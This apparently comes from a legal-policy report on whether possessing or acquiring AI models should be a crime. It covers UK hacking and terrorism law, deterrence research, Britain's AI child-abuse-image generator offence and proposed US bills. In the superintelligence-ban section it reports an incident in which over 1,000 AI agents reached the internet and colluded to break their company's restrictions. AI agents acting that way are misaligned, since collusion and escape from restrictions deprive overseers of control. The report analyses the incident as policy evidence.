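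The defendant can answer a section 57 charge by denying the purpose, and a section 58 charge by giving a reasonable excuse, which can include journalism or academic research. He has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence (the weaker burden described earlier), and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Courts have limited section 58 too. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, so an ordinary street map does not count, even if a terrorist would find it useful. But the Lords also decided that a mentally ill prisoner who claimed to have collected such material to provoke his guards would not have a reasonable excuse, so the offence can still cover people with no terrorist aim. The requirement that the information call for an explanation suits AI fairly well. It would exclude a coding assistant on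 a home computer but include a model that somebody has retrained to break into hospital computer systems.

### What carries over to a copyable file

The 25-year minimum for possessing smallpox is poorly suited to AI models. It depends on the finding that nobody outside government control has a legitimate reason to possess the weapon, and no legislature could honestly say that about a general-purpose model used by clinics and programmers. Smallpox is also much harder to obtain. Congress noted that only two official collections of the virus remained, so anyone else who has it must have gone to unusual trouble or found a forgotten sample, while someone who has an open-weight model may only have clicked on a link. A legislature might reach the same finding about a model adapted for mass killing, but it would have to draft a definition that excluded the ordinary version.

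A possession law would be harder to draft for model weights than for a virus. The smallpox law covers certain derivatives that share more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, and officials still had to ask the US Department of Justice how far the definition reached. A similarity test would be nearly useless for weights, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its weights almost unchanged. The test could therefore give the same result for the dangerous copy and the original. The Budapest Convention's test of purposeful adaptation avoids this problem because it depends on why somebody changed the tool rather than how much of it changed.

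Some rules of evidence also assume physical objects. The Budapest Convention lets a country require several items before possession becomes a crime, and its drafters thought the number would help to prove intent. Having fifty stolen passwords does suggest a criminal plan, but someone may have fifty copies of a model only because their computer makes regular backups.

American law lets the attorney general obtain a warrant to seize a biological agent with no apparent peaceful use, and in an emergency officials can seize and destroy it without one. The state can keep a seized agent without sending anyone to prison, after a civil hearing that has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial and lets the holder show that he had a peaceful purpose. Legislators could adopt the same procedure for model weights, though seizure would be somewhat less useful there because other copies of the file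 may exist.

German law gives immunity to someone who prepares a computer crime and then abandons it. He must give up the plan voluntarily, destroy the tool or report it to the authorities, and remove any danger he has created that others will carry out the crime. Someone who retrained a model and kept it to himself could meet these conditions. If he had already shared it online, he might lose the immunity even if he regretted what he had done, because he could no longer remove the danger.

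The fault requirements of the hacking-tool laws would be the easiest part to apply to AI models. Proof of intent, an exception for authorised testing and a low maximum sentence for obtaining the tool would all work for a file that both attackers and defenders use. The rules on suppliers would need more change. Section 3A sets the same 2-year maximum for supplying a tool as for obtaining one, and the American law on listed biological agents sets a 5-year maximum both for unregistered possession and for transfer to an unregistered person. Equal maximums are reasonable for a vial, which normally passes to one new holder per transfer, but much less suitable for model weights, because a single upload could reach thousands of people.

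## Do heavier possession penalties reduce crime in practice?

Heavier penalties probably deter some people from possessing something banned, but there is much weaker evidence that they prevent the violence that might follow. The studies concern robbers, drug users, gun owners and drunk drivers, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The most informative ones examine American laws that punished theft as heavily as robbery for some repeat offenders.

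### Equal sentences for theft and robbery

The "three strikes" laws described earlier spread to 24 American states between 1993 and 1995. California's law, which took effect in 1994, went furthest. A conviction for a serious or violent crime counted as a strike. An offender with one strike received double the usual sentence for any later felony (the American term for a serious crime). An offender with two strikes faced 25 years to life for any later felony, so a robbery carried no heavier penalty than a felony theft.

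Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. Under California's three-strikes law, a burglary could count as a first strike but a theft could not, and after the first strike every felony counted. Someone who committed a burglary and then a theft therefore had two strikes, but someone who committed the theft first had only one. Iyengar measured how the difference in reoffending between these two groups changed once the law took effect.

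People facing a third strike became 14 percentage points less likely to commit another crime within two years of release, a 28% drop. Among those who did reoffend, the share committing violent crimes rose by 9 or 10 points. They committed more robberies and fewer burglaries, as Stigler would have predicted. When Iyengar reran the analysis as if the law had begun in 1992, she found no such shift, so an older trend is a less likely explanation.

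This kind of response to a penalty can either reduce or increase violence, depending on what share of reoffenders were already violent. Iyengar's figures imply that about half of these people would have reoffended without the law. For every 1,000 people, the law would then cut the number of reoffenders from 500 to 360. Suppose that 30% of reoffenders committed violent crimes before the law and 39% did afterwards. The number of violent reoffenders would fall from 150 to about 140. If the share instead rose from 20% to 29%, the number would grow from 100 to about 104. The starting shares of 30% and 20% are invented for illustration.

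The law seems to have reduced violent crime in California overall. Iyengar estimates that it prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending but added about 21,000 by pushing the remaining offenders towards worse crimes, a net reduction of about 53,000 a year. Some of this apparent reduction was crime that moved to other states, where she estimates that offenders who left California committed about 50,000 crimes a year.

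Iyengar could not fully establish that anyone had switched to a worse crime. Thieves may have stopped offending while robbers continued, which would raise the violent share of crimes without anyone becoming more violent. She points to an increase in rapes where the offender also faced a burglary or theft charge, which suggests that some burglars had become more willing to attack people. Her working paper had not been peer reviewed, and her records left out juvenile and out-of-state convictions, so she may have miscounted some people's strikes.

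### Did the laws lead to murders?

A robber who faces 25 years in prison under a three-strikes law may kill a witness to avoid being caught. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, tested for this effect using crime data from all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. They compared the change in homicides after each state's law passed with the trend in other states, adjusting for factors such as unemployment, the number of young people and the prison population. The laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Other crimes showed almost no rise, so a general crime wave in those states is unlikely to explain the result.

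Very few robbers would have to respond to a penalty this way to produce such an increase. Marvell and Moody calculate that there were about six murders for every 1,000 other violent crimes. If one more of those 1,000 crimes had ended in a killing, homicides would have risen by about 17%.

Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the analysis with 188 American cities. Homicides rose by 13–14% in the short run and 16–24% in the long run in cities in states with three-strikes laws, compared with cities elsewhere, according to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because both teams studied the same laws over nearly the same years, so anything else that made those states different in the mid-1990s could have skewed both results.

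The differences between states also fit the explanation poorly. By July 1998 California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law, while most of the other states had probably made almost no use of theirs. Yet Marvell and Moody found the smallest rise in homicides in California and the second smallest in Georgia, the states with the two harshest laws. They suggest that criminals elsewhere wrongly feared the laws, and that in the strictest states the deterrent effect cancelled out the extra killings. Both are possible, but it is hard to believe that rarely used laws led to more murders than one used thousands of times.

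The size of the effect is uncertain too. Homicide rates were already rising slightly faster in the three-strikes states, by 3.2% between 1992 and 1993 compared with 0.9% elsewhere. Homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998 in New York, which had no such law, and excluding New York reduces the estimated short-run increase to 7 or 8%.

Iyengar found that murder became a smaller share of reoffenders' crimes in California after the law. She suggests this was because the state could still execute someone for a planned murder, so killing a witness to a robbery carried a heavier penalty than the robbery itself. If she is right, California kept some marginal deterrence at the top of its penalty scale while losing it lower down.

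In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019) tested whether American sentences follow the theory. They combined the sentence lengths of a sample of prisoners with estimates of each state's maximum punishment and cost of policing over 50 years. As the theory predicts, sentences rose faster with the severity of the crime in states that had higher maximum punishments and could police more cheaply. This is mainly evidence about how states punish. An earlier draft bears more directly on offenders, reporting that crimes were less severe where penalties rose more steeply with severity. But a state with few serious crimes may find it easier to reserve its longest sentences for them.

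### Fewer drug arrests, but no clear fall in violence

Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, tried to separate the effect of threatening a harsher sentence from the effect of keeping people locked up. They followed Californians who had faced two charges that could count as strikes. Some left prison with two strikes, and others with one because the court had convicted them of a lesser offence on the other charge. If luck with lawyers, witnesses and judges explained much of this difference, the two groups should have been similar apart from the penalty they faced for another conviction.

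*The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review by the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that the people with two strikes had about 15% fewer arrests a year. That is a modest drop for a very large increase in punishment, since Helland and Tabarrok estimated that a third strike raised the typical prison term from a little over 5 years to 22. On those figures, making sentences 10% longer reduces crime by about 1.2%. The same comparison showed no difference in Illinois and New York, which had no three-strikes law, but did show one in Texas, which had a similar law.

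Open Philanthropy then obtained the data and separated the arrests by type of crime. People with two strikes had 31% fewer drug arrests, but only 0.3% fewer arrests for the major violent and property crimes. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10%, so there could have been a moderate effect in either direction. Still, the threat of 25 years in prison appears to have deterred mostly drug offences, which include possession, and to have hardly affected crimes with a direct victim.

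Even the drug result is open to doubt. The people with two strikes already had fewer drug offences on their records, and overall the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain. Arrests also count only the people police catch, and drug users who faced life in prison may have hidden their drugs more carefully, just as the owner of a banned model might encrypt it. Iyengar adds that the share of cases going to a jury rose by almost 10% after the law, because many defendants saw no point in a plea bargain. The law may therefore have changed who ended up with a second strike.

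If the pattern is real and carries over to AI, a severe penalty would reduce the number of people with a banned model but do little to protect the hospital. In Katyal's crack cocaine example, too, the heavy penalty may have had more effect on the conduct it punished than on the harm lawmakers cared about.

### Gun possession in Massachusetts

Massachusetts offers a more direct test because it imposed a mandatory prison sentence for possession itself. The Bartley-Fox law of 1975 set the sentence at one year for possessing an unlicensed gun, and the legislature later increased it (Jonas, 2025, *Crime and punishment*). The minimum is now 18 months (Dankoff, 2023, *Mandatory Harm*).

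Early evaluators credited the law with a substantial fall in gun assaults, which began before the law took effect. If the law caused that early fall, it must have done so through publicity, because no court could yet have sentenced anyone under it. A one-year sentence was enough to attract that publicity. The result therefore gives some support for making possession an offence, but little for punishing it with a very long sentence.

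A fall in gun assaults can also overstate the benefit, because people without guns may use knives instead. Knife attacks would probably kill fewer people, so the switch would still save some lives, but total deaths and serious injuries are a better measure.

A law against gun possession can prevent killings that nobody planned, because a man who leaves his pistol at home cannot shoot anyone in a street argument. But an attack on a hospital network is planned, and the attacker would have weeks to get a model. A law that only made him less likely to have one on a given evening would achieve little.

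Long possession sentences are also expensive. In mid-2013 California held about 6,900 people on third-strike sentences, by Open Philanthropy's count. About 500 were there for drug crimes and another 750 for a mixed group of offences, mainly weapon possession. The state was spending about $47,000 a year on each prisoner in 2010, so a 25-year term would cost nearly $1.2 million. A small part of that would pay for several investigations into people who had threatened to attack someone.

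### The chance of being caught

Criminologists commonly believe that a higher chance of punishment deters people more than a longer sentence does. Drink-driving laws are a useful test, because they punish a driver for creating a danger whether or not he hits anyone. Open Philanthropy reviews a 1982 book by H. Laurence Ross that collected studies of these laws from Europe, North America and Australasia.

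In October 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell noticeably, especially late on weekend nights, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. Ross suspected that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being tested, and that they gradually discovered how small it was. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

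Longer sentences made even less difference. Finland raised its maximum for drink-driving from two years to four in 1950, and to eight for fatal accidents in 1957, without any obvious drop in accidents or deaths. Ross thought this was because the length of a sentence matters less to people who do not expect to be caught, and because police and judges tend to avoid penalties they think are excessive. Both reasons would apply to a 20-year sentence for possessing a file on a home computer. Judges might look for ways to acquit a hobbyist, which would lower the expected penalty that the legislature had tried to raise.

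A law against possessing dangerous models could follow the British pattern. Many people might delete their copies after the first news reports, then start downloading again once they noticed that nobody they knew had gone to prison. A government that judged the law by its first year would overestimate its effect.

The most encouraging evidence for certainty of punishment comes from Hawaii, where Judge Steven Alm started the HOPE programme for people on probation, most of them with drug problems. They had to phone a hotline every morning and take a random drug test on days when their group was called. Anyone who failed was jailed almost immediately, but only briefly. In a randomised trial with 493 people, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive after a year, against 46% under ordinary probation. The HOPE group also spent about half as many days incarcerated.

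Other places copied the programme with much less success. The table gives the share of people arrested again, from Open Philanthropy's review.

| Place | Follow-up | Ordinary probation | Swift and certain jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

Neither of the smaller differences is clearly distinguishable from chance. The programmes punished most violations, usually within days, so poor execution does not obviously explain the results, and experts have not agreed on what does. Alm argued that other officials had copied the sanctions but neglected the treatment and support that went with them. If he is right, certain punishment deters best when people also get help to change.

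Making punishment more certain still appears to reduce crime more than making sentences longer, though the difference is smaller than people often claim. Open Philanthropy cites an estimate by Klick and Tabarrok that 10% more policing reduces crime by about 3.5%, nearly three times the effect of making sentences 10% longer in California. The comparison is rough because police also prevent crimes by being present, and the two increases do not cost the same.

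Certain punishment is also hard to achieve for some offences. Hawaii could drug-test people because they were on probation and had to cooperate. Governments have no comparable way to routinely check ordinary citizens' hard disks.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of a longer sentence can strongly deter people when it applies to them personally. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early by suspending up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the suspended part as well as the new sentence. Open Philanthropy describes a study by Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, who found that each extra month of suspended sentence reduced a person's chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, so an extra year would lower it by about 1.9 points, from an average of about 11.5%.

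People with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison, so the study cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effects of prison itself. Open Philanthropy still thinks that deterrence explains much of the result. Each prisoner knew exactly what he would face, whereas few people could name the maximum sentence for a crime they had never committed. A police letter stating the penalty and giving a known downloader a month to delete the file might therefore do more to deter him than doubling the maximum sentence would, but it could also alarm someone planning an attack into acting early.

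### Rare and planned attacks

None of these studies followed terrorists or people preparing weapons for mass killing, and Italy's early release excluded people convicted of terrorism. Most of the offenders had committed common crimes, often because of addiction or poverty. The findings are most relevant to the curious hobbyist. They are somewhat relevant to criminals who attack hospitals, since these criminals also want money and hope to stay out of prison.

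Heavier penalties might deter someone planning a mass killing more than they deter a street robber, because the planner has more time to learn the law and how often the police catch people. But he may want the result so much that no sentence would stop him. The Californian evidence suggests that some offenders plan around a law. Iyengar found that among people facing a third strike who reoffended, the share doing so outside the state rose by 8.5 percentage points. The owner of a banned model could keep his copy on a rented server abroad without moving there himself.

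We may never learn from experience whether heavier possession penalties reduce the worst attacks. Marvell and Moody had data on about 17,000 to 25,000 American homicides a year in the 1990s, and their result is still doubtful. Suppose that without a possession law there would be one mass killing with an AI model every ten years on average, and that a badly designed law doubled the rate. We should then expect four attacks over the next 20 years instead of two, but there would be about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer, in which case the figures would show no sign of the increase.

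## Where is possessing an AI tool already a crime?

The clearest example is a British law against AI models adapted to make sexual images of children. Anyone who possesses one will face up to five years in prison, even if they never use it. Parliament passed the law in April 2026 as section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but by late August the government had not brought it into force. British law on "nudification" tools, which make fake naked pictures of real people, is already in force but punishes only those who make or supply the tools.

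### What the offence covers

Section 72 adds an offence, section 46A, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing for use in creating child abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. Because a "thing" can be a program, data or a service, the offence can cover a complete model, a small file that changes what a larger model produces, or a website that makes images to order. The offence also covers things that only help with creating the images.

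The images do not have to show a real child. The offence applies to tools for making photographs, images that look like photographs, and some drawings and cartoons ("prohibited images" in English law). Scotland's version of the offence, in section 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, omits the drawings and cartoons.

The words "made or adapted" limit the offence to tools with a particular purpose, much as the Budapest Convention does for hacking tools. The offence covers a copy of a general image model that someone has trained on abuse photographs to make illegal pictures, but not the general model itself just because a user could get such a picture out of it.

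Once a tool meets that description, prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder adapted it himself or meant to use it. This is much stricter than Britain's law on hacking tools, which requires proof of criminal intent.

The main worry about the wording is how it applies to general image models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. But like the prosecutors' guidance on hacking tools, the factsheet does not bind a court. The developer of an ordinary image model probably does not commit the offence, because he made it to produce pictures in general. The case is harder if someone trains a model on legal pornography, learns that it readily produces sexual images of children, and releases it anyway. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts,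 or how a court should treat a tool with several purposes.

### Why the government wanted it

Making, possessing and sharing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, was already a crime, but the models themselves were legal. According to the factsheet, offenders train ordinary image models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of one child, and some earn a lot of money by selling the resulting models. Someone who sold such a model but kept no illegal images might not have committed an image offence.

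The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, supplied much of the evidence. It found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives this as an increase of 26,385%, which means the charity had found only 13 the year before. The figures are good evidence that the problem is growing quickly, but because they count videos, they don't show how many people have such a model or how many would delete it because of a new law.

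The government also argues that AI images harm real children. Offenders use them for grooming and blackmail, and large numbers of artificial images could make it harder to identify the children in genuine ones. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes how these laws, once justified almost entirely by the need to protect identifiable victims, are now also justified by public safety and the behaviour of offenders.

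The case for punishing possession is stronger when someone has trained the model on pictures of a real victim, because she has good reason to object to a stranger keeping a tool for producing new images of her abuse, even if he never runs it. This makes such a model closer to Husak's example of illegally held radioactive material than ordinary model weights are. The argument does not apply to a model that can only draw cartoons of imaginary children.

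### What the accused has to prove

Section 46A requires the accused to prove his defence, which raises the fairness problem discussed earlier. He can escape conviction by proving that he did not know what he had and had no cause to suspect it. This might protect someone who downloaded a file with a misleading description, but it would not protect someone who overlooked an obvious warning, even if he did not realise what the file was.

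A defendant also has a defence if he proves that someone sent him the tool without his asking and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Curiosity is not a defence, nor is an honest intention never to use the tool.

The accused has a separate defence if he can prove that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world. The wording does not limit this defence to the police, so a researcher who works alone could rely on it if he could convince the court that this was his purpose. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, also have defences.

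Parliament could have made these defences easier to use by giving section 46A the rule it applied to another offence in the same Act, that of trying to stop someone from reporting child abuse. Under that rule, the accused only has to present enough evidence to raise his defence, as under the Terrorism Act.

### Internet companies and their managers

An internet company does not commit the offence just by carrying a user's file or keeping a temporary copy to speed up delivery. A company that stores files for its users, such as a model-sharing site, is also protected if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out. This protection applies even if the company never checks for such files, so this law gives it little reason to start checking.

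If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen is also guilty. A court can send that person to prison, while it can only fine the company. A manager who was merely careless is not liable under this rule.

The offence also applies to British citizens and companies that act abroad, so a British citizen could not escape it by moving to another country and keeping the model there.

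### How five years compares with the penalties for images

The table gives the maximum sentences in England and Wales. The maximums for image offences come from the Protection of Children Act 1978, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

| Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Possessing a prohibited drawing or cartoon | 3 years |
| Possessing an image generator | 5 years |
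| Making, adapting or supplying an image generator | 5 years |
| Possessing an abuse photograph, or an AI image that looks like one | 5 years |
| Making or sharing an abuse photograph, or an AI image that looks like one | 10 years |
| Helping to run an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse | 10 years |
| Raping a child | Life |

Someone who has a generator for realistic images faces up to five years in prison for keeping it and up to ten for using it. The higher maximum gives him a reason not to use it, even if he expects the police to search his home. Sharing an image he has made does not raise the maximum further, but a judge can still give a longer sentence for it, and it makes him easier to catch.

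Suppose, using invented figures, that police catch 2% of people who only keep a generator, 5% of those who also make images in private, and 20% of those who share them. If everyone caught received the maximum sentence and served sentences for multiple offences at the same time, the expected penalty would be about five weeks for keeping the generator, six months for making images and two years for sharing them. The increase from six months to two years comes entirely from the higher chance of being caught.

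For drawings and cartoons, possessing a tool that produces only prohibited images carries a maximum of five years in prison, while possessing the images carries three. Someone who makes a large collection and then deletes the tool therefore faces a lower maximum. This is a rare case in which British law punishes possessing a tool more heavily than possessing what it produces. Judges can reduce the disparity by giving short sentences for such tools, and in Scotland the offence does not cover them.

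The equal maximum for keeping and supplying a generator is harder to defend, since one upload can reach thousands of people. In the same Act, Parliament set a higher maximum for publishing a pornographic image of strangulation (five years) than for possessing one (two years). The ten-year offence of helping to run an online service for child abusers may cover some people who distribute generators, but prosecutors have to prove that the distributor intended to facilitate the abuse.

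In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months in prison for the generator offence must also register with the police as a sex offender. In Northern Ireland, the threshold is six months.

People who have only a generator will probably be hard to find. The Act lets border officers scan a traveller's phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images. The scan detects only images that are already in a police database, so it would miss a model file and any new pictures the model had made. The police will probably find most generators while searching a computer for images, when the owner already faces a more serious charge.

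### Has the offence begun?

Ministers decide when section 72 takes effect. On 25 August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked it as not in force, so nobody could have been charged under it before then. Another group of offences took effect on 6 November. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* describes them as bans on certain pornographic images and does not mention image generators.

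The offence could also start at different times in different parts of the UK. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Scottish ministers set the date for Scotland and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set the date there. Until all three versions are in force, keeping a file could be a crime in England but legal in Scotland.

People who already have a generator will have to delete it before the offence takes effect. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, IBTimes UK reports, so the November bans apply to pictures saved years ago, including those in cloud storage. The same reasoning would apply to a generator. Deleting a generator within a reasonable time is a defence only for people who never asked for it, so someone who deliberately downloaded one while it was legal could not use that defence.

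### Testing models without breaking the law

A developer testing whether an image model can produce abuse images has to try to make it produce one. If it does, he may have committed the offence of making an abuse image, which carries up to ten years in prison. He might argue that he was preventing crime, but few companies would want to rely on a court accepting that defence.

The bill originally dealt with this only for tests connected with child abuse image generators. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, announced a wider power that would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Later that month, he presented it to the House of Lords as a defence for "authorised persons" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

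Section 111 of the Act now lets the government authorise people to test whether a technology can make illegal images, or whether someone has adapted it to do so. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the permission. It can also make breaking the conditions an offence, punishable only by a fine. Authorisation can give testers a defence to both the generator offence and the older image offences.

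The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make detailed regulations. On 28 November, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* (2026) listed only one set of regulations under the Act, which concerned reports of intimate images. If section 72 started before the testing regulations, a safety researcher who kept a generator to study it would have to prove that the general defence for preventing crime applied to him.

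This kind of licensing scheme would also suit the hospital's security team, but it would help a lone researcher only if the government authorised people without an employer.

### Nudification tools

Section 99 of the Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike the offence on child abuse image generators, it does not cover possession, so merely having a nudification app does not break this law.

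The difference probably exists because an adult can consent to appear in a fake intimate picture, but a child cannot consent to appear in an abuse image. A supplier therefore has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, but the child abuse offence has no equivalent defence.

Section 99 also includes a test for tools with several uses. A person is guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think he was making or supplying the tool to create fake intimate images. A court could consider, for example, how he advertised an app as well as what it can do. This test gives makers of general image models somewhat more guidance than the words "made or adapted" do.

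This offence has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's guide for police forces to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

Using such a tool on an adult without consent is a separate crime. The offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult took effect on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Someone who has the app but has not used it therefore still has a clear legal reason not to use it. But the police cannot arrest him or take the app merely because he has it, even if they think he is about to use it on a colleague.

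An app that makes fake nude images from photographs of anyone might fall under both laws. If its maker designed it for pictures of adults but it works equally well on pictures of children, prosecutors could argue that it is also a child abuse image generator. If a court agreed, anyone with the app on their phone could be committing an offence, but if it disagreed, someone who chose the app to make images of children could legally keep it.

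### Other countries, and chatbots

The European Union has been revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to make it a crime to use AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such abuse. A directive takes effect through each country's own laws, so national legislatures will partly determine whether merely possessing one of these systems is a crime.

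The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but not people who possess or supply the tools for making them. A ban on private possession of such tools might also face constitutional problems, as prosecutors did over AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg*.

In 2026 the British government proposed making companies that provide AI chatbots follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, which Ofcom can enforce with heavy fines. A possession offence would be of little use against chatbots that produce illegal material, because their customers never have the model. Customers can still go to prison for illegal material they get a chatbot to make.

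## Which bills would imprison people for training, acquiring or holding an AI model?

Two bills in the US Congress could imprison people for up to 20 years for acquiring certain AI models, though neither was close to becoming law in late 2026. A Tennessee bill would have imposed at least 15 years in prison for training some kinds of chatbot, but legislators turned it into a request for a study. The three bills mainly cover building or obtaining a model, whereas Britain's generator offence also covers possessing one.

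### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that outperforms people at most mental work. The sponsors' announcements mention developing and deploying such a system. According to Tom's Guide, the ban also covers acquiring and distributing one, so a person could break the law just by downloading one.

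Tom's Guide reports that the 20-year maximum applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. A hobbyist who ignored credible warnings that a model might be superintelligent could therefore go to prison. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

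The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a model no better than an ordinary person would have counted as superintelligent. The ban might have covered chatbots that millions of people already use, since these match an ordinary person at translating, summarising, programming and much else.

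The sponsors' announcement, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives the later definition, under which a system counts if it exceeds human performance across most domains. That removes the easiest objection to the earlier definition, but a court would still need to know whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. A model could outperform the average adult years before it outperformed the specialists. A system also counts if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which nobody could safely test directly.

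Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. This ban might matter sooner, because a model far short of superintelligence could have one of these characteristics. A program that bluffs at poker deceives people in a sense, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the law defined deception.

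The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that "advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A home computer doing 100 trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that figure, so the pause mainly affects large companies. It might still apply to the man with the hospital plan. If he retrains a downloaded model that took more than 10^25 operations to build, his copy also meets the threshold, and a prosecutor could argue that he was developing it during the pause. The sponsors say their penalties apply to violations of both the pause and the permanent ban.

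Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but the main nuclear penalty, for possessing an atomic weapon, is at least 25 years. The bill is stricter in one respect, because it requires only recklessness where the nuclear law requires knowledge. Someone may be honestly unsure whether a model exceeds human performance in most domains, whereas people usually know whether they have an atomic bomb.

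The best argument for the bill is that a superintelligent system might do harm without anyone choosing to misuse it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The earlier objection to possession offences, that harm depends on a later human choice, is much weaker if the system could attack a hospital on its own.

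But the argument is stronger for punishing people who run such a system than for punishing people who only store its weights. The bill apparently sets the same maximum sentence for acquiring a system as for deploying it, which also weakens marginal deterrence. A developer who has secretly built a banned system already risks 20 years in prison, and releasing it would not add to that unless the courts imposed consecutive sentences.

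Federal law punishes some deaths much less severely. Involuntary manslaughter, which covers many killings through gross carelessness, carries up to 8 years under 18 U.S.C. 1112. Someone who recklessly acquired a banned system and hurt nobody could receive more than twice that maximum. But federal law can punish the catastrophes that worry the sponsors more severely than acquiring the system, because deliberate murder and attacks with weapons of mass destruction can bring life imprisonment or death.

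Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. In Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in the autumn. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

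### Could downloading a Chinese model bring 20 years?

Senator Josh Hawley introduced his bill in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that sent American technology shares down. U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban importing AI technology developed in China, exporting AI technology to China, and most joint research. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* also lists a ban on American companies investing in Chinese AI.

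TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, with sentences of up to 20 years and fines of $1 million for individuals. Those figures match the maximum criminal penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the bill applies to illegal imports. TechInformed also mentions fines of $100 million for companies, but the bill sets that amount for a separate offence, doing research with Chinese organisations.

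A download is less clearly an import. Hawley's bill borrows definitions of three export terms from the 2018 Act but does not define "importation". A prosecutor could argue that downloads count, because the bill's definition of technology includes software, and a ban on importing software would achieve very little if it covered only physical copies. A defendant could answer that importing normally means bringing goods through customs. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to treat digital files sent into the country as imported "articles" under an older trade law. The bill requires the commerce secretary to write regulations within 90 days, and those might address downloads.

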